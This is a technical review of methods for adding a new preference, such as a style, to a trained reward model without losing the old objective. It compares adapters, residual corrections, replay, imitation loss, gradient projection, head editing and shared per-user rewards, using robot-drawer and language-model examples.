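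The style model has to learn everything from the new pairs. A few hundred pairs may be enough for a robot and a simple style, but probably not for a second language reward model trained from scratch. Developers can instead freeze the old language reward model and train a second reward head on its internal representation. The first head still gives the old score, and the second gives the style score with almost no extra computation. This requires access to the model's internals, and it works only if the frozen representation already contains the features the style depends on.

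### A correction added to a fixed reward

Cao and colleagues fix one reward and train a second network to correct it. With x for the robot's state and action, the score is

R(x) = r₀(x) + r′(x, r₀(x)).

The fixed part r₀, called the prior, can be any existing reward, such as a hand-written formula or a trained network. The correction r′ also receives the prior's value as an input. Training on preference pairs updates only r′, but the loss uses the sum r₀ + r′, so r′ learns what the prior lacks. For the drawer, if the prior is 3p and the labels reflect overall preference, r′ should learn 2s, up to a constant.

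An adapter also learns a correction, but that correction passes through the later layers of the old network. This method instead adds its correction, r′, to the old network's final score. Subtracting r′ therefore recovers the old score exactly, and halving r′ halves the correction for every behaviour. Developers can adjust the balance between the old and new objectives after training without relabelling any data.

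The old term stays exactly as it was, but its sum with the learned correction r′ may contradict it. In a button-pressing task, the researchers reversed the sign of a useful prior so that it rewarded the wrong behaviour. The correction outweighed the prior, and the robot still reached 100% success. This flexibility helps when the prior is wrong, but when the prior is an objective that the developers want to keep, it lets a few bad labels override that objective. Labels about style alone would train r′ to cancel the reward for the drawer's progress, as they would with an adapter.

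Unlike an ordinary adapter, r′ has a limited output, because its last step is a tanh function that keeps it between −1 and 1. It can therefore change the gap between two steps by at most 2, which could protect the old order where the gap is larger. For example, suppose that for an arm working from the left, a closed drawer scores 3 and an open one scores 0. After any correction, the closed drawer scores at least 2 and the open one at most 1, so their order can't change. A half-closed drawer with an old score of 1.5 could still overtake the closed one.

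Cao and colleagues chose the bound for stable training, and they keep the prior on a similar scale so that r′ can outweigh it. Developers who want to protect an old reward should instead choose a bound smaller than half the gaps they need to preserve. They should also fix the old reward's scale, because the paper's rescaling uses statistics that can change during training.

### Results on robots

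In the button-pressing task, the researchers first learned a reward from 50 demonstrations. When they fine-tuned this reward model on preferences, the robot's success rate stalled at 20%. When they instead kept the reward fixed as a prior and learned a correction to it, the success rate reached 100%. The fine-tuning failure differs from the one in Drawer-Close, where the reward model had trained on preferences from the start. In the button-pressing task, the reward model's gradient fell almost to zero when training switched from the demonstration loss to the preference loss, so the model stopped learning.

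The method also did well with few or faulty labels. With 500 labels spread over training, PEBBLE, which learns its reward from preferences alone, fell below 60% success in button pressing, while correcting a prior written by hand or by GPT-5 kept success at 85% or more. When 10% of the labels were wrong, correcting the hand-written prior gave 98.8% success, compared with 16.0% for the method it extended. When 15% were wrong, success was 46.0% and 2.3%, respectively. In a test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons in total, agents again learned faster with the corrected reward than with PEBBLE.

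The researchers then moved policies from simulation to a real Franka Panda arm without further training:

| Task | Simulation steps | PEBBLE | Fixed prior plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push a cube | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push a cube | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up a cube and move it | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
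| Pick up a cube and move it | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

Cao and colleagues describe each figure as an average over five training runs with 20 episodes each. One figure is 33.3%, which can't be a plain average over 100 episodes, so the figures may leave out the best and worst runs, as the averages in their simulations do. The gap in the hardest task is far too large for this to matter.

These results show that a fixed prior speeds up learning, but not how well the method keeps an old objective while adding a style, because the priors were rough guesses at the same task that the labels described. In the pushing task, for example, the prior only rewarded moving the hand towards the cube. The experiments used between 100 and 10,000 labels, mostly more than the 20 to 400 in Marta and colleagues' study. Nobody seems to have compared a residual correction with an adapter on the same reward model.

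Developers could also combine the two. They would run the frozen model once for the old score, and once with an adapter and a new reward head for the correction. The correction could use the old model's features, and the old score would stay exactly the same. Each combined score would take two passes through the network, which is very little compute for the drawer's reward model but a lot for a large language model.

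### Replay of old comparisons

Developers who still have the old comparisons can mix them into the new training data, which is called replay. Co-training, the form of replay used in the robot study, usually preserved less of the original return than the adapter did.

The mixing ratio matters because the old labels don't depend on the new style. Suppose the old and new sets contain equal numbers of pairs that differ only in the side the arm works from. The old labels split evenly between the sides, while 88% of the new ones favour the right. In the combined set, 69% of labels favour the right, so the loss is lowest when the model scores the right 0.8 points above the left, instead of the 2 points that the new labels alone would give. With 25 old pairs for each new one, as in Drawer-Close (5,000 to 200), the gap would be only 0.06 points.

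Developers without the old comparisons can use the old model to label new pairs. Training on these labels would teach the new model to copy the old one, including its mistakes. This method also has the same problem with the mixing ratio.

The best evidence for replay in language models comes from a baseline in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from eight finished reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters, and the new objective was to stop rewarding polished answers with hidden faults. Their test set, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of a sound answer and a "hacked" one, which contains one of 13 kinds of fault, such as invented court cases or missing caveats. In the legal and policy pairs, which the researchers built themselves, the two answers have nearly the same length on average.

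For the baseline, they froze the reward head and trained rank-16 adapters on 157 of these pairs, mixed with three or five times as many general comparisons. With the five-to-one mixture, accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points on the kinds of fault each model had handled worst. On the other kinds, it rose in all eight models, by an average of 2.2 points. Three models got worse on RM-Bench, a broader test of reward models, but by at most 0.6 points.

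This may be the closest published parallel in language models to the drawer problem, since a small adapter changed a working reward model with few new pairs and little forgetting. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the adapter without replay, so we can't tell whether the adapter or the replay preserved the old scoring. The general comparisons probably also favoured sound answers, so the old and new labels would rarely have disagreed. The learning rate, 0.000005, was also 20 to 40 times lower than the best adapter rates for harmlessness and summaries in Sidahmed and colleagues' experiments, so the adapters may have caused little forgetting because they learned little.

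### Protecting general judgement through the loss

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, an early study of the same problem in language models, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward models, each on one of four styles: academic, business, entertainment or literary. They had ChatGPT answer about 13,000 questions in each style. For the academic reward model, for example, they ranked the academic answer to each question above the other three and an ordinary answer, which gave about 52,000 comparisons.

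These are style-only labels, but they are fairly safe here, because ChatGPT wrote all four styled answers to each question and the answers in a pair were probably similar in quality.

The researchers found two ways to preserve general accuracy. One was to train the general reward model on more varied comparisons before teaching it a style. The other was to add an imitation loss during style training:

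loss = preference loss + μ × imitation loss.

The imitation loss trains the network to predict the preferred answer word by word. This may help because the internal representation must stay useful for modelling language, so the preference loss can't reshape it as freely. With μ = 0.1, the model kept much more of its general accuracy and lost almost no accuracy on the new styles. With μ = 1, style accuracy fell noticeably.

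| Training before the style | Training on the style | Average style accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Preference loss | 77.89% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Preference loss | 83.07% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | With imitation loss, μ = 0.1 | 82.90% |
| More varied general comparisons | Preference loss | 82.16% |

Cheng and colleagues show the general accuracies only as curves, so it's hard to say how much accuracy each method preserved. The imitation loss needs no old comparisons, but it needs a language model whose weights the developers can train. The drawer's reward model doesn't predict words, so the loss has no direct equivalent there. The experiment also used far more new pairs than an individual owner could supply.

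### Removing the conflicting part of an update

*HPSv3++* trains all the weights of an image reward model but restricts the direction of each update. At every step, it computes one gradient from a batch of new pairs, g_new, and another from a batch of old pairs, g_old. If their dot product is positive, a small step for the new pairs also helps with the old ones, and the new gradient stays as it is. Otherwise, the method uses

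g = g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / ‖g_old‖²] g_old.

This subtracts the part of the new gradient that points against the old one.

Suppose a reward model has one weight for the drawer's progress and one for the side. For each loss, the table gives the negative gradient, which is the change in the two weights that lowers that loss fastest. The formula works the same way for negative gradients as for gradients.

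| | Progress weight | Side weight |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs | +1 | +3 |
| Old pairs | +1 | −2 |
| New update after projection | +2 | +1 |

The dot product is 1 × 1 + 3 × (−2) = −5, and the squared length of the old vector is 5, so the formula adds the old vector once to the new one, which gives (2, 1). This is perpendicular to the old vector, (1, −2), so a very small step leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged. The step still lowers the loss on the new pairs, but half as fast as the original update.

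The guarantee holds only for that batch and for very small steps. An optimiser can also break it. *HPSv3++* uses AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. In the example, AdamW's first step would raise both weights by about the same amount, and a change of (1, 1) increases the loss on the old pairs.

The projection also can't distinguish interference from a change that the owner wants. The side is irrelevant in the old pairs, so once the model starts to reward the right-hand side, training on those pairs lowers that weight again. The method treats this as a conflict and slows the learning of the style from +3 to +1.

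In the experiment, the model trained on 191,466 new pairs, with 285,000 old pairs as the reference. Accuracy on the old test set fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%. On the new pairs, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for aesthetics and from 67.4% to 79.8% for following the prompt. The paper's headline accuracy of 86.7% on the old test set comes from a later training stage with more data and a changed reward head, so it isn't evidence for the projection.

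The paper doesn't report a run without the projection, so we can't tell how much forgetting the projection prevented. It also doesn't compare the method with ordinary replay, which would be the natural baseline because both need the old data. Developers could apply the same formula to the gradients of an adapter's A and B matrices, which would restrict the update in a way that low rank alone doesn't.

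### Editing the reward head

The main method in Liu and colleagues' paper, HARVE, changes a reward model without training it. It applies to reward heads that multiply the internal representation h by a list of weights w. For each kind of fault it targets, HARVE finds the training pairs in which the model prefers the hacked answer. It then averages the difference in h between the hacked and the sound answers. This average gives a direction that the model wrongly rewards. With P as the projection onto all the targeted directions, the new head is

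w_new = w − αPw.

This α is the strength of the edit and is unrelated to the α in the adapter weight. Suppose a head gives correctness a weight of 3 and impressive citations a weight of 2, and the edit targets citations. The weight for citations becomes 0 at α = 1 and −0.5 at α = 1.25, where the model slightly penalises them. Liu and colleagues chose a strength above 1 for all eight models, so every edited head penalises what it used to reward.

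HARVE can only weaken or reverse a preference that a head already has, so it can't add an arbitrary new objective. If a head's score doesn't depend on the side the arm works from, its weight for the side is 0, and the formula leaves it at 0. A developer could use HARVE to stop a reward model from favouring long answers, and a high α would make the model favour short ones.

Liu and colleagues report that HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted faults by an average of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 points over the stronger fine-tuning baseline. Their results table implies larger average gains of about 24.0 and 16.6 points. The improvement is large by either calculation, but the paper's appendix shows that the fine-tuning baselines were the low-rank adapters with replay. The comparison therefore does not show whether HARVE outperforms full fine-tuning, and the adapters' low learning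 rate may have made them easy to beat.

HARVE did less well at preserving the models' other abilities. The researchers write that accuracy on untargeted faults improved in all eight models, but their table shows losses of 0.4, 1.6 and 1.9 points in three of them. The adapters trained on the five-to-one mixture had no such losses. HARVE's average on RM-Bench rose in seven of the eight models, but the researchers also used RM-Bench to choose α, so the result isn't an independent test. The average can also hide losses in individual areas. In one 3-billion-parameter model, it rose by 3.6 points while accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. The researchers didn't train any policies on the edited models.

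### Sharing reward functions across users

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use "low-rank" in a different sense. In an adapter, the rank limits the change to a weight matrix. In LoRe, it limits how much users can differ from each other. The method learns a small set of B reward functions and gives each user a personal weighted sum of them:

R_user = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B.

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible answer, every row is a weighted average of the same B rows, so the table's rank is at most B.

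In the experiments, the researchers froze a finished language reward model and trained a linear layer that turned its internal representation into B scores. For a new user, they kept this layer fixed and learned only the B weights. The table compares the accuracy for new users with that of a single reward function for everyone.

| Data | Comparisons per new user | One reward for everyone | LoRe |
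|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, real conversations | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated test suits the method unusually well because the researchers modeled each user as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models. The results on real users are more informative, and the gain on PRISM is impressive given so few comparisons.

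But a new user benefits only because other people have already supplied data. The simulated test used 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 earlier users. If none of them had cared which side a drawer closes from, no mixture of the shared functions could express that preference. LoRe also doesn't automatically protect an old objective, since a new user's weight on any function can be zero. Developers could keep the old reward as one of the functions and require a minimum weight for it. Bose and colleagues also suggest training the earlier layers with low-rank adapters, so one model can use both kinds of low rank.

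### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method depends largely on what the developers still have and what the labellers can judge. The numbers of new pairs given below were used in the experiments and are not minimums.

| Method | Needs | New pairs | Guarantee for the old reward | Better choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | Old weights | 20–400 (robots) | Developers can switch the adapter off | There are few pairs, no old data, and the new objective can build on the old model's features |
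| Weighted sum with a style reward | Old scores | Not tested here | The old term stays exact | Labellers can judge style alone, and the balance may change later |
| Fixed reward plus correction | Old scores | 100–10,000 (robots) | The old term stays exact, and a bound can limit the correction | Labels reflect overall preference, and the old model must stay untouched |
| Replay | Old comparisons and weights | 157 (language, with an adapter) | None | Old data is available and rarely disagrees with the new labels |
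| Imitation loss | Weights of a language model | About 50,000 | None | There is no old data but plenty of new text |
| Gradient projection | Old comparisons and weights | 191,466 (images) | Only for very small steps on the current old batch | Both datasets are large, and the model has to change a lot |
| Head editing | Reward head and internal representations | 157 (language) | The hidden layers stay unchanged | The goal is to remove an unwanted preference |
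| Shared reward functions | Comparisons from many users | 4–50 per new user | None without a minimum weight | Many users want variations on known preferences |
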